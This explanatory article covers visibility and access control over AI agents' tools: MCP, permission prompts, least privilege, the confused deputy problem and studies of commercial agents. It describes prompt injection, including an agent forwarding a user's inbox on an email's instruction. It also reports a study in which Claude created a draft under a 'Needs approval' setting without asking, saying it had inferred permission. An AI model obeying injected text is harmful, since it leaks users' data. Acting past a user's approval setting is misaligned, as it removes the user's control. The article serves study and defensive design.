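# Visibility and access control over the tools and data sources used by AI agents

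## What an agent's tools are and who can see them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. A tool is any program, database, plugin or API (an interface through which one program requests something from another) outside the model that the agent can call, such as a calendar, a web search or a company's customer records. A language model without tools can only produce text, but tools let it act, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. How much an agent can help or harm its user therefore depends largely on which tools it has.

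Visibility concerns who can find out which tools an agent has and what it did with them. Access control concerns which calls the agent may make and who decides that. A person may have either one without the other, such as being able to watch every call but not stop any of them.

### How a model calls a tool

The model does not run tools itself. *How tool use works*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic for developers who build on its Claude models, describes tool use as a loop. An application sends the model the user's message and a set of tool definitions. If the model needs a tool, it replies with a structured request containing the tool's name and input values. Ordinary software then performs the operation, such as a database query, and sends the result back to the model along with everything that came before. The model then either requests another call or writes its final answer. It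 receives the tool's definition and results, but never its code.

A tool definition is short. In OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, it consists mainly of a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a formal list of inputs. OpenAI's software inserts the definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that the model reads along with the conversation. The definitions take up space there and OpenAI bills for them, so the company suggests offering fewer than about 20 tools at the start of a turn and letting the model search for rarely used ones. The definitions included in the model's input can therefore change during a task.

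Who can watch a call depends partly on where the operation runs. Usually the developer's own application runs it. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the application usually receives information about a search only after it has finished. *Tools*, a guide from the software hosting company Cloudflare, describes another variant called Code Mode, in which the model writes a small program that calls several tools, passes results between them and returns only the final value. The intermediate results stay inside a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and need not reach the model. A user may see a single "ran code" entry for a program that made ten tool calls. Cloudflare recommends Code Mode for long chains of operations but acknowledges that direct calls are easier to inspect.

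### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by separate programs. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user deals with, such as a chat program. It keeps the full conversation and handles the user's consent. A server is a program that offers tools, such as those of a calendar. The host contains a separate client to connect to each server. The client sends the server a "tools/list" request to get the tool definitions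 and a "tools/call" request to use a tool. By design, a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

### One request and five calls

Suppose an AI office assistant has a calendar, a customer database, a web search and an email tool, and its user types, "move my meeting with the client and tell them why". The request doesn't give the client's name or the reason, so the agent has to find both. It might proceed like this.

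| Call | Inputs the model writes | Result | What the tool provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search calendar | All events this week | Thursday 10:00, Dana Ortiz of Northfield; Thursday 9:30, hospital appointment | The search (it already stores the calendar) |
| Look up customer | "Dana Ortiz" | Email address; Lisbon office; a note that two invoices are overdue | The lookup, and the account that made it |
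| Search the web | "Lisbon public holidays next week" | Tuesday is a holiday | The query, without Northfield's name |
| Change calendar | Northfield meeting to next Wednesday, 10:00 | Changed | The old and new times |
| Send email | Dana's address; a message that proposes Wednesday "because I have a hospital appointment" | Sent | The recipient and the whole text |

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the usual names for the parties in *Visibility into AI Agents*. The user gives the agent its instructions. The deployer operates the system and serves it to users; here that could be the user's employer or a software firm. The tool provider maintains the tool. The deployer can in principle see everything in the table, because it all passes through the deployer's system, but the deployer may choose not to collect or store it. If the deployer rents the model from another company, that company's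 servers receive the same material, because each new request repeats the earlier messages and results.

Each tool provider sees its own row, but this separation is imperfect in practice. One company may supply both the calendar and the email, and so see three of the five rows. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* lists an anonymized conversation number that tool calls from ChatGPT have carried since January 2026. A provider can use this number to link the requests it receives within one session. MCP also lets a server's developer choose inputs to be copied into message headers, where network equipment along the way can read them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, advises against doing this with passwords or personal data.

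Whoever built the host decides what the user sees. At minimum, the user sees a closing line such as "I've moved your meeting to Wednesday and let Dana know why." That line would be accurate, but the user could read it without learning that a customer now knows about the hospital.

### What a user might see

A user might see which tools exist, their full definitions, each call, and each result. Products can offer any of these without the others.

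Knowing which tools exist is the least demanding form of visibility. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend that applications make clear which tools the model has. For the office assistant, a list of four names would be enough, and it might surprise a user who had not realised that the assistant could reach customer records. The list can go out of date because a server's tools may change over time. The tools may also differ with the permissions of the account that requests them.

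An MCP tool has a description that informs the model and an optional title for display. A screen that shows only titles therefore omits the text that steers the agent. Users could also read the description. OpenAI advises developers to check whether an intern could use a tool correctly given only what the model gets, and a definition that passes this check should be clear to most users too.

The maintainers recommend a clear visual sign whenever the agent calls a tool, and they want applications to show the user the inputs before the call goes out, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. This check would have caught the hospital appointment. But a call's inputs do not always show the whole operation. OpenAI tells developers not to make the model fill in values that the application already has, so a refund tool may take no inputs while ordinary code supplies the order number. It also tells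 them to merge functions that always run in sequence. In its example, a call that queries a location would then also mark it. This advice is sensible engineering, but it means that an accurate display of the call can leave out which order the agent refunded or what it altered.

Results matter most when they contain text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. When an attacker puts such text in a tool definition, the attack is called tool poisoning. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, which involves summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the chat service Slack. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox, then posts the summary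 as requested, and the user may notice nothing because the task was finished. The note on Dana's customer record or the web page about holidays could carry the same kind of instruction. A user who could see the calls would see an extra email going out, but would need to see the results to find the instruction that caused it.

The MCP recommendations for tool results cover checking them before they reach the model, and let the application decide whether the user sees them. What the user sees can differ by design from what the model receives. According to OpenAI's documentation, when a tool returns a result for one of ChatGPT's interactive panels, the model reads one part of it word for word, while another part goes only to the panel.

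### What a user might do

Seeing an agent's tools is of limited use to a user who can't act on what they see. A user might be able to perform the same operation as the agent, refuse a tool call, or withdraw the agent's access.

The office user can presumably open the calendar and move the meeting by hand, but may not be able to search the customer database, since the company may have given a login only to the assistant. The database is an AI-only tool if the user has no way to do the lookup. If the user can get the same record through an ordinary web page, the agent merely has an AI-specific interface, which is a way of calling the operation that is built for the model. The two are easy to confuse because MCP's extension for interactive panels lets developers mark a tool as available only to the model, even though the mark applies to one interface and the user may well have another. People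 disagree about whether anyone should build tools that really are AI-only.

Users usually refuse a call through a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse a tool call before it runs. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny calls, but the Model Context Protocol project acknowledges in its overview that the protocol cannot enforce its principles on consent. Being asked about every call is tiresome, so many products rely on standing rules, which are decisions made in advance to allow, ask about or refuse a class of tool calls. On the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) gave an example in which a tool that a trusted server has marked as read-only runs without a prompt, while a request to delete files opens a dialog listing them. Under such a rule, the office assistant would search freely but stop before sending the email. This seems a reasonable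 place to stop, although the searches it runs without asking are also how a stranger's instructions would get in.

Withdrawing access means disconnecting the tool so that the agent can no longer call it. This does not unsend Dana's email or remove the note about overdue invoices from the conversation that the model reads.

Deployers can rely less on the user's vigilance by granting the agent less access in the first place. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. For this request, the assistant needs to read the week's events and one customer record, change one meeting, search the web and write to one address. A login that can edit every customer record goes far beyond that. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, cites the example of the code-hosting company GitHub, which runs its MCP server read-only for automated agent workflows, sends changes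 through a separate job with its own permissions, and keeps a list that determines which tools an agent can see. Shi and colleagues stress that least privilege is difficult to apply because nobody knows at the outset exactly what a task needs. The office assistant could not have known whose record to look up until it had searched the calendar.

An audit log is a lasting record of who or what made each tool call, under whose authority and with what result. The MCP maintainers recommend that clients log tool use for this purpose. The release candidate for the July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol (2026), standardised the labels that let a deployer follow one call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls in turn. The deployer also chooses how much the log contains. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard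 for recording what software does, recommends recording the number of tokens (units of text) the model produced, but makes the message history, with its tool calls and results, opt-in. Without that history, the deployer may be unable to reconstruct what the assistant told Dana, but recording it means storing information about an employee's medical appointment.

### The 2024 proposal for visibility into agents

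That trade-off recurs throughout a 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, written when agents were far less capable and MCP did not yet exist. They defined visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used, and assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to get it.

An agent identifier marks an agent's output to show that an agent was involved, or which agent it was. On a request to a tool, the identifier could be a simple header. It could also come with an "agent card" listing details such as the tools the agent can access, its permissions and the people responsible for it. A tool provider could then refuse agents that lacked certain security guarantees. Real-time monitoring checks the agent's actions automatically as they happen. Chan and colleagues thought it best suited to clear rules, such as limits on tools or bans on leaking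 sensitive information. They suggested that a deployer could pause a suspicious action until the user explicitly approved it, much as banks do with unusual payments. Real-time monitoring can work without keeping records. For example, a chat filter can delete a message without saving the chat. Activity logs keep records for later investigations. The deployer's logs show how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may show more about the tool's own effects.

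The authors presented these as options to study and did not call for immediate adoption. They warned that if agents do much of what people now do themselves, records about agents become records about their users, which governments or deployers could abuse for surveillance. To limit this risk, they proposed collecting more information only where the risk is higher and giving each party the least detail that its purpose requires. They also acknowledged that people who run agents on their own hardware have no deployer to monitor the agents or keep the logs.

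Most of this information would go to regulators, tool providers and deployers. In the proposal, users are mostly people whom the records describe or who must approve flagged actions, and much less often people who want to inspect their own assistants. Limited forms of some of the proposed measures have since appeared. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, each request includes the name and version of the client that sent it, which is the least specific kind of identifier. The email provider in the office example could use this to tell which application had asked it to email Dana, but not whether the user had read the message first.

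## The case for and against tools that only the AI can use

Some software designers hold that an agent should never be able to do something for its user that the user could not do in some other way. This would rule out AI-only tools. So far, its supporters present this as a design principle, not a legal requirement. It is easily confused with least privilege and with the separate demand that people and agents use identical interfaces.

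### What a ban would forbid

Let U be the set of operations the user may perform by any route, such as a web page, a phone app or a typed command. Let A be the set the agent may perform for that user, and let T be the set the task needs. A ban on AI-only tools requires A to lie within U (A ⊆ U), while least privilege requires A ⊆ T.

Suppose the office assistant holds a full login to its user's calendar and another to the customer database, which the user cannot open.

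| Operation | User may do it (U) | Agent may do it (A) | Task needs it (T) | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the Northfield meeting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Delete the whole calendar | Yes | Yes | No | Least privilege |
| Look up Dana's email address | No | Yes | Yes | The ban |
| Edit any customer's record | No | Yes | No | Both |

An assistant can comply with the ban on AI-only tools without satisfying least privilege, and vice versa. If it had exactly its user's logins, it would comply with the ban but could still wipe the calendar while moving one meeting. An assistant that could open only Dana's record in a database would satisfy least privilege there, but it would break the ban if its user couldn't open that record too.

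An agent that obeys both rules can do only what is in both U and T, so it cannot finish a task that requires something the user may not do. For example, it cannot email Dana the new time if her address is only in the database and the user may not look it up there. Under the ban, the company would have to let the user look up the address, have a colleague supply it, or not send the email. The ban therefore pushes companies to reconsider what they let their staff do as much as what they let their agents do.

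The ban does not cover how anyone calls an operation, so it permits AI-specific interfaces. Many objections to the ban are actually objections to removing those interfaces.

Limiting an agent to the operations its user may perform (A ⊆ U) may not protect a database if those operations are defined too broadly. A user who may open any customer record could, in principle, copy all ten thousand by hand, while an agent with the same permission could do it in minutes. A company that has relied on human slowness to prevent such copying would have to treat bulk copying as a separate operation with its own permission.

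Taken literally, the ban would also cover harmless tools that exist only to run the agent. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes a tool in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that lets the model ask the user a multiple-choice question and wait for a reply. The user has no equivalent tool and doesn't need one. It seems best to apply the ban only to operations that read or change something with controlled access.

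### Checking, taking over and contesting

A user who can repeat an operation does not have to take the agent's word for the result. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, had agents make a small change to a code repository and then inspected the repository themselves, because agents that fail can write the same report as agents that succeed. In one run the agent asked for a review of its change and correctly counted the files in a folder, but had never applied the change. No error appeared and the program exited normally, so a user who could read only the agent's report would have had little reason to look further.

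Users can check what an agent read by reading the same source, but repeating an action such as sending an email would send a second one. They can usually check a change by looking at its result, for example in the sent mail folder. This argument therefore strongly supports a right to read whatever the agent reads or alters, but gives weaker support to a right to make every change oneself.

Some agents leave behind code that a person can run. In *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, Ronacher (2025) had an agent investigate a crashing program by writing short Python snippets, then asked it to save the steps as a script. The investigation took about 45 seconds and seven tool calls. The script took less than five seconds, and Ronacher could run it himself without an agent.

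Users may also need to take over a task halfway. In *MCP vs CLI*, Zechner (2025) describes a tool he built that lets an agent operate other programs in a text window. He could open the same session in a second window and work on the problem alongside the agent. The office user cannot do this with the customer database. If the assistant moved the meeting and then broke down, the client might still expect the user on Thursday, and the user might have no address to write to.

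Contesting a decision raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the assistant refuses to offer Dana a discount because her record shows two overdue invoices, and the user believes she has paid them. The user needs to see the record to argue the point, but may not need to operate the database, as long as somebody who can correct it will consider the complaint. People routinely dispute banks' decisions without access to the banks' software. This seems the weakest of the three arguments for the full ban, although it does count against tools whose results the user can never see.

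### The confused deputy problem

An agent with more authority than its user can give that user a way around the limits on their own access. Programmers call this the confused deputy problem, after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on language usage in a system directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing records were lost.

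Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and being unable to specify which it was using for which file. The office assistant is in the same position. Its user cannot open the customer database but can ask which customers are behind on their payments, and the assistant may well answer. The ban would prevent this because the assistant would have no database access that the user lacked, so the company would not have to rely on a model to withhold data from the person instructing it.

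The ban does not prevent prompt injection, another version of the problem, in which a stranger writes an email or a web page that makes the agent misuse the user's own authority. If A equals U, the stranger may be able to do anything that the user can. Only a smaller A helps here, and that requires least privilege. Roughly, the ban protects a company from its users, while least privilege limits the damage from anyone who gains control of the agent.

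Hardy did not propose a ban, since the compiler still had to write to a statistics file that users must not touch. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", each of which identifies a particular file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have the output written there.

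This solution leaves part of the compiler's authority outside U and prevents the user from directing that authority. A company could do the same with an agent, but it would be harder because a language model chooses the inputs to its tool calls after reading a mixture of the user's instructions and other people's text, whereas the compiler's code determined which output went to which file. Software outside the model would have to attach the right authority to each call. If a company cannot build that software, a ban would provide much of the same protection, though more crudely.

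### CrabOS: one entry for people and agents

*CrabOS* (Yang and Ma, 2026) applies a more ambitious version of the principle to an operating system, built at Peking University, on which people and agents take turns at the same work. The system stores tasks, memories and documents as readable text, and an agent can refer directly to the page or passage that a person has open. Its third design principle is to remove the private tool layers that developers build for AI. Every caller, whether a person, an app or an agent, must use the same entry point, which makes its actions auditable.

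Yang and Ma do not argue from users' rights. Their complaint is that agents can do too little, because an agent cannot use a function that no developer has packaged as a tool, even when the computer already offers it to the person at the keyboard. In the notation above, they want A to grow towards U. They also accept that opening everything to AI would be unsafe, so each call goes through five stages. If the office assistant ran on CrabOS and tried to email Dana, the stages would work roughly as follows:

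1. Subject binding ties the call to an identified caller. The system establishes the identity from the connection itself, so the assistant cannot simply declare that it is the user.
2. Contract resolution works out which system function the call amounts to, here sending an email, and what the limits of that function are.
3. Policy enforcement compares the call with the caller's permissions and resource limits, and rejects it if it exceeds them.
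4. The authorization gate holds the call until the user confirms it, if the security policy requires explicit consent.
5. Capability dispatch passes the call to the service that sends the email.

A person and an AI that share an entry can still have different permissions. Yang and Ma suggest that the system might allow a person's edit to an open document but ask for extra authorization when an AI starts a sweeping change. This is consistent with both the ban and least privilege. However, none of the five stages, as they describe them, compares the agent's permissions with the user's, so an administrator could apparently write a policy that let the agent read a file its user could not, and the call would pass. Guaranteeing A ⊆ U would require another rule.

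The design has considerable drawbacks. Many agents do much of their work through a shell, a program such as Bash that runs typed commands. CrabOS has no built-in shell, because shell commands could bypass the shared entry. An agent that needs one must connect to a separate environment over SSH, a standard method of remote login. CrabOS controls that connection but makes no assumptions about the remote environment, so the individual commands presumably don't go through the five stages. Existing programs also need a new front end before people and agents can share them fully.

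Because people and agents use the same entry point, the log can cover both. Yang and Ma see this as an advantage because an agent that takes over a task can read what the person has just done. They also suggest using these records to train language models. Employees may be less willing to be recorded. Chan and colleagues worried that records about agents would become records about their users, and this system would record the users directly.

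The case studies in *CrabOS* cover the agent's memory, awareness of what the user is doing, coordination among several agents, and records of past operations. They compare the design with those of existing products without measuring differences in speed, errors or users' success. CrabOS therefore shows that a system can follow the principle, but gives no evidence that people do better work with it or catch more of an agent's mistakes.

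### WebMCP and the command line

A less drastic approach is to give the agent its own interface but keep it on the page that the user is looking at. *WebMCP* (Walderman, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Google, 2025) proposes a way for websites to do this. A web page offers functions with written descriptions, an agent in the browser calls them, and the page changes in front of the user. The proposal aims to let people keep sight and control of the page, replace unreliable simulated clicks, let developers reuse existing code, and help assistive technologies. Its stated non-goals include fully autonomous agents and the replacement of human interfaces, which are to remain primary.

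In one of its examples, Maya is looking for a dress to wear to a wedding, and the shop's page lets her filter only by colour and size. Her agent calls a function that returns descriptions and photographs, picks out the suitable dresses, and calls a second function that makes the page show just those. Maya could look at every dress herself, but the example gives her no button that displays an arbitrary selection, so the second function is technically an AI-only tool. It doesn't seem to harm anyone, which suggests that a sensible ban would cover access to information and the power to change things, but not every convenience.

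In another example, Jen designs a flyer on a website without noticing that the site also sells prints. Her agent finds the ordering function and offers it to her, and the site takes her to a checkout page to confirm. Ordering prints was already in U, but that was little use to Jen until she knew about it. A company could comply with A ⊆ U by providing a human route that is hidden in a menu.

WebMCP is still experimental. Google (2026) describes it as a proposed standard that developers can try in Chrome from version 149. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft states that it is not a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, or on its standards track. Keeping human interfaces primary is a goal of the proposal, but that does not by itself oblige a website to offer people every function it offers agents.

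Command-line tools, which are run by typing a name and some options, are an older kind of shared interface that many programmers use, since a person and an agent can type the same thing. De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, argues that this explains the popularity of coding agents that work in a terminal, the text window where people enter commands. Models handle text well, and the person sees the request, the agent's actions and the approval in one stream. A raw API would also suit the model, but people could not easily oversee the agent's work through it. De Masi makes a design argument and ran no experiment, though he proposes one in which people would supervise the same task through a text stream or an opaque replay. He acknowledges that visual and spatial work needs more than text.

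People and AI agents can share a program but use different options within it. Poehnelt's *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents* describes building a command-line tool for Google's office software with agents as its main users. To create a spreadsheet, a person would rather type a series of short options, such as a title and a time zone, than one long nested block of data. The block suits models better, since it can express more and matches the format Google's servers expect. Because most teams don't have the resources to maintain two tools, Poehnelt recommends supporting both input methods in the same program, which gives agents their own interface without reserving any operations for them.

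Most office workers never open a terminal, though. De Masi answers that they can now state a request in ordinary language and let a model write the command. That helps them start a task but is little help in checking the agent's work, because they would have to rely on a model to do it. A company that offers a command-line tool as its staff's means of access may formally satisfy A ⊆ U while leaving them as dependent on the agent as before.

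### Whether agents need tools of their own

The first argument against a ban is that models perform better with tools designed for them. Anthropic advises developers to shape tools to the model's abilities, and the Claude Code team needed three attempts to build its question tool. The team first added questions to the tool that presents a plan, which confused the model. It then asked the model to write questions in a special format, which the model did unreliably, before finding that a separate tool worked. The team also found that such tools go out of date. An early version of Claude Code had a to-do list to keep the model on track, but later models treated the list as something they had to follow, and the team replaced it.

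*SWE-agent* (2024), an early experiment, gave language models commands designed for searching and editing code. With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of the 300 programming problems in SWE-bench Lite, 64% more than it solved with only a shell. Without the special file editor, it solved 10.3%.

This advantage dates from when models were much weaker. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on a related set of 500 problems, with Bash as its only tool. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two sets of problems differ, but purpose-built commands are no longer necessary for good results on this kind of work. The SWE-bench team now runs its own Bash-only ranking to compare models without special tools.

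Weaker models may still benefit from purpose-built tools. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports tests of agents on Android phone tasks, using either Bash alone or Bash plus four purpose-built tools. The extra tools raised the success rate of GPT-5.3 Codex, the weakest model with Bash alone, by 11.8 percentage points in one agent program and 14.3 in another. No other combination of model and agent program changed by more than 1.4 points. The tools helped partly because they handled quotation marks and other special characters, which often go wrong in Bash commands.

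The most useful experiment for judging a ban on AI-only tools changes the interface and holds the operations fixed. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) compares MCP and command-line versions of the same operations, using six models in simulations of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, scored 20.1% on household tasks with MCP and 56.7% with the command line, but on shopping it did better with MCP, scoring 64.4% against 59.5%. The scores of DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model tested, never differed by more than 3.8 points between the two interfaces. So the interface can make a large difference to some models even when the operations are the same, and no single interface suits all models.

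This evidence is a weak argument against a ban on AI-only tools. A programmer can search and edit files without SWE-agent's commands, so the commands satisfy A ⊆ U. The evidence is a stronger argument against CrabOS, because Yang and Ma want to remove the AI's private tool layer itself. If a weak model needs that layer to get special characters right, removing it would cause errors. Judging by the results for stronger models, this problem is probably shrinking.

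### Comparing MCP with the command line

Programmers have debated whether agents work better through MCP or through typed commands. If MCP were much better, preferring tools that people can also use would make agents much less effective.

Zechner tested this in August 2025 by writing the same tool in both forms. The tool, terminalcp, lets an agent operate interactive programs in a terminal. He compared both versions with tmux and screen, two established command-line programs that can do the same job. Claude Code attempted three tasks with each of the four: finding out why a program crashed, working through some exercises in a live Python session, and operating another coding agent, including switching its model and collecting its complete answer. It attempted each task ten times with each tool, for 120 runs in total.

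| Tool | Success rate | Total cost | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| terminalcp through MCP | 100% | $19.45 | 51 minutes |
| terminalcp by typed commands | 100% | $19.95 | 66 minutes |
| screen | 67% | Not given | Not given |

Screen failed every time on the task with the other coding agent. Tmux cost about $22 in total. It was 10 to 22% cheaper than terminalcp on the two simpler tasks, but terminalcp was 39% cheaper on the third.

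Zechner concluded that the choice between MCP and commands hardly mattered here, and that a tool's design and documentation mattered more. The MCP version was faster partly because Claude Code had a smaller model inspect each shell command for malicious content but did not do this for MCP calls. It would be odd to count the speed gained by skipping a safety check purely as an advantage. Zechner admits that the study was informal. It used one agent program, and the agent reported whether it had succeeded before Claude judged the transcripts. He advises developers whose users already have a shell to build a good command-line tool, which is simpler and more portable, and to add an MCP server on top if they want one.

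A larger comparison by Alier Forment and colleagues was also inconclusive, by their own account. They gave seven agent programs and five models a single task with six steps, such as finding a reported problem and applying a correction. In the 13 cases where the same program and model completed the task with both MCP and the command line, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as much input text, with a median of 0.93. The choice of agent program mattered far more, as the program that used the most input text used 20 times as much as the one that used the least. Two of the programs did not support MCP, and they completed every run in the main experiment.

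Both studies used tasks for which good command-line tools exist, and Alier Forment and colleagues acknowledge that MCP would plausibly do better on tasks without such tools. When good command-line tools do exist, developers seem to give up little performance by choosing an interface that people can use too.

### Safety, secrets and money

Other objections to the ban concern what a company can safely or affordably give its users.

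A narrow tool made for the agent can be safer than the user's own access. The office user can email anything to anyone, but the company could give the assistant a tool that only sends a standard message proposing a new time to people already on the invitation. The assistant could not have used such a tool to tell Dana about the hospital, and an attacker could not use it to forward the inbox. The ban permits this tool because the user can send the same message from their own account. Some restrictions also make more sense for agents than for people. Poehnelt's program rejects file paths that lead outside the current folder and identifiers with stray characters, because models invent such paths and identifiers more often than people mistype them.

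But a purpose-built tool can still be broad. Ronacher's tool runs any Python code the model writes. He concedes that this may remove some of the remaining safety, but argues that the risk is not dramatically worse than with an agent that can already run Bash.

The difficult case is a narrow tool for data that the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose only the assistant can look up a named customer's email address, and it can retrieve nothing else. If the company responded to a ban on AI-only tools by giving all its staff a login to the whole database, everyone would be worse off. It could instead put the same narrow lookup on a web page for staff. That would satisfy the ban, which requires only that the AI's access (A) not exceed the user's (U), even if U is small.

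Some tools use passwords or access tokens that neither the user nor the model should see. Poehnelt's program can read these from settings outside the conversation, so the agent doesn't have to log in. This is good practice and doesn't conflict with the ban, which applies to operations, not credentials. A user who can move a meeting through their own login can perform the same operation as the assistant without seeing its token. A conflict arises when the token gives the assistant access to more than the user is allowed to access, which puts the assistant in the same position as Hardy's compiler.

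Separate credentials can also help keep agents to their assigned tools. In an early trial by Alier Forment and colleagues, only six of 21 runs used only the MCP tools provided, and telling the agent to use a particular interface made no material difference. The team then removed the credentials and connections that allowed the alternatives. After that, all 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls used only the command line, although some of the MCP runs still used other tools as well.

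Trade secrets usually concern how a tool works, not who may use it. A search engine, for example, can answer anyone's query without publishing its ranking formula. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that keeps an agent's code and model confidential inside protected hardware while still letting the user obtain evidence of which components ran and a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. A provider with this kind of system could keep its methods private and let users call and audit its tools.

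Secrecy is a stronger reason to make a tool AI-only when using the tool can reveal the secret. One example in Omega's design is an agent that consults a fraud-scoring service. Someone who could query such a service freely might learn which transactions escape suspicion, which seems a good reason to reserve it for the agent. But reserving it helps only if something other than the model's discretion limits what the user can make the agent ask, because otherwise the user could have the agent score a hundred invented transactions.

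Licences and cost are harder objections to answer. A firm may have paid for its assistant to search a legal database but not for every employee to do so. A better interface will not solve this, because the contract excludes those employees. Other tools are AI-only because the provider has built an MCP server but neglected to build a page or command for people. A strict ban on AI-only tools would make firms pay for the missing access or give up the tool. An exception seems tolerable if users lack access because of price, the contract allows the assistant to pass on what it finds, and users can at least see each search and its results.

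Exceptions are much harder to defend when the company withholds an operation from users because they could do harm with it. Suppose a tool finds a time when five colleagues are free, for a user who isn't allowed to read their calendars. If the tool gives the model all five calendars and relies on it to mention only the free hour, the user can ask the model about the rest. Ordinary code could instead compare the calendars and return only the free hour, but then the company could safely let the user run the same search, so the tool wouldn't need to be AI-only.

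## What current products let users see and control

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined how much control users had over five commercial agents in May and June. Two were Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer. The other three were OpenAI's Codex, which also works on the user's computer, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer. These agents mostly offered either frequent permission prompts or automatic review by a model, and users could hardly inspect that review.

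### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner set up each agent with a new account in a clean environment and looked through its menus for permission settings. Where they could, they granted limited access, either to a Gmail account made for the experiment or to a folder on the computer. They then asked the agent to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each setting in a new session. Finally, they withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it. A user could do all of these tasks by hand, so the walkthroughs did not cover AI-only tools.

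| Agent | What the user can set | What Michael and Roesner observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, including permission to delete files | Asked first, but old sessions kept the permission for good |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval in advance | Asked before every action that needed permission |
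| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | Opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, or automatic review by a model | Asked by default |

The Claude result matters most because a user who chooses "Needs approval" would expect to approve every call. With that setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's developer console showed that the application had marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. They concluded that a model sometimes reviews calls without telling the user, who can prevent this only by removing the agent's access to the tool.

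The console entry is good evidence that the application skipped the prompt, but it doesn't show why. Claude may not know how the software around it works, and a fixed rule that exempted drafts would look the same to the user. A draft does little harm. If the office assistant had only drafted its email to Dana, the user could still have deleted the line about the hospital. But the user has no way to find out what else the application exempts.

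Codex handles this more openly. Its automatic review has a separate setting, which is off by default and can be turned off again at any time. But the setting covers every tool in the session, so users can't let the reviewer approve file edits while still approving emails themselves. ChatGPT's chat mode asks about every action, and users can't set a standing rule to reduce the number of prompts. Automatic checks can also overrule a user's permission as well as replace it. In chat mode, ChatGPT refused to send an email whose text imitated a prompt injection, citing OpenAI's safety checks, even though the researchers had asked for that exact email.

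Accounts of ChatGPT's agent mode differ. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, or to approve or deny what it did there. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which is based on public information up to December 2025 and not on tests, reports that the agent needs the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout. The agent may ask for approval only at points OpenAI has chosen, with no way for users to add others. Michael and Roesner may not have reached one of those points, since they do not report trying to buy anything. OpenAI may also have changed the product between the two studies.

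Withdrawing access was hardest in Claude Cowork. Michael and Roesner found no setting that revoked its permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session reopened from the history still had it, contrary to the warning that Cowork displayed. As far as they could tell, a user could revoke it only through the operating system's controls, where these exist, or by uninstalling the program. They also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found permissions that in practice covered more than the user had selected, and missing or deceptive options for revoking access.

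All five products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could see what each agent did but not how its software reached the decision. A walkthrough can show that a control failed on a particular day, but it is much weaker evidence that a control works, because a model that displays an approval prompt before sending one email may not do so before sending the next.

### Approval prompts in other software

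Researchers can read the code of open-source agents, so they have to guess less about how these agents work. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what happens by default when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool in 41 open-source projects, of which 25 were applications and 16 were kits for building agents.

Seven of the applications, including the code editor VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI, ask the user for approval before running a tool. The command-line version of Codex also asks, unless the tool's provider has labelled the tool as harmless, so the provider has some control over whether the user is asked. Qwen Code lets a model decide. The other 16 applications and all 16 kits have no approval step unless somebody adds or switches one on.

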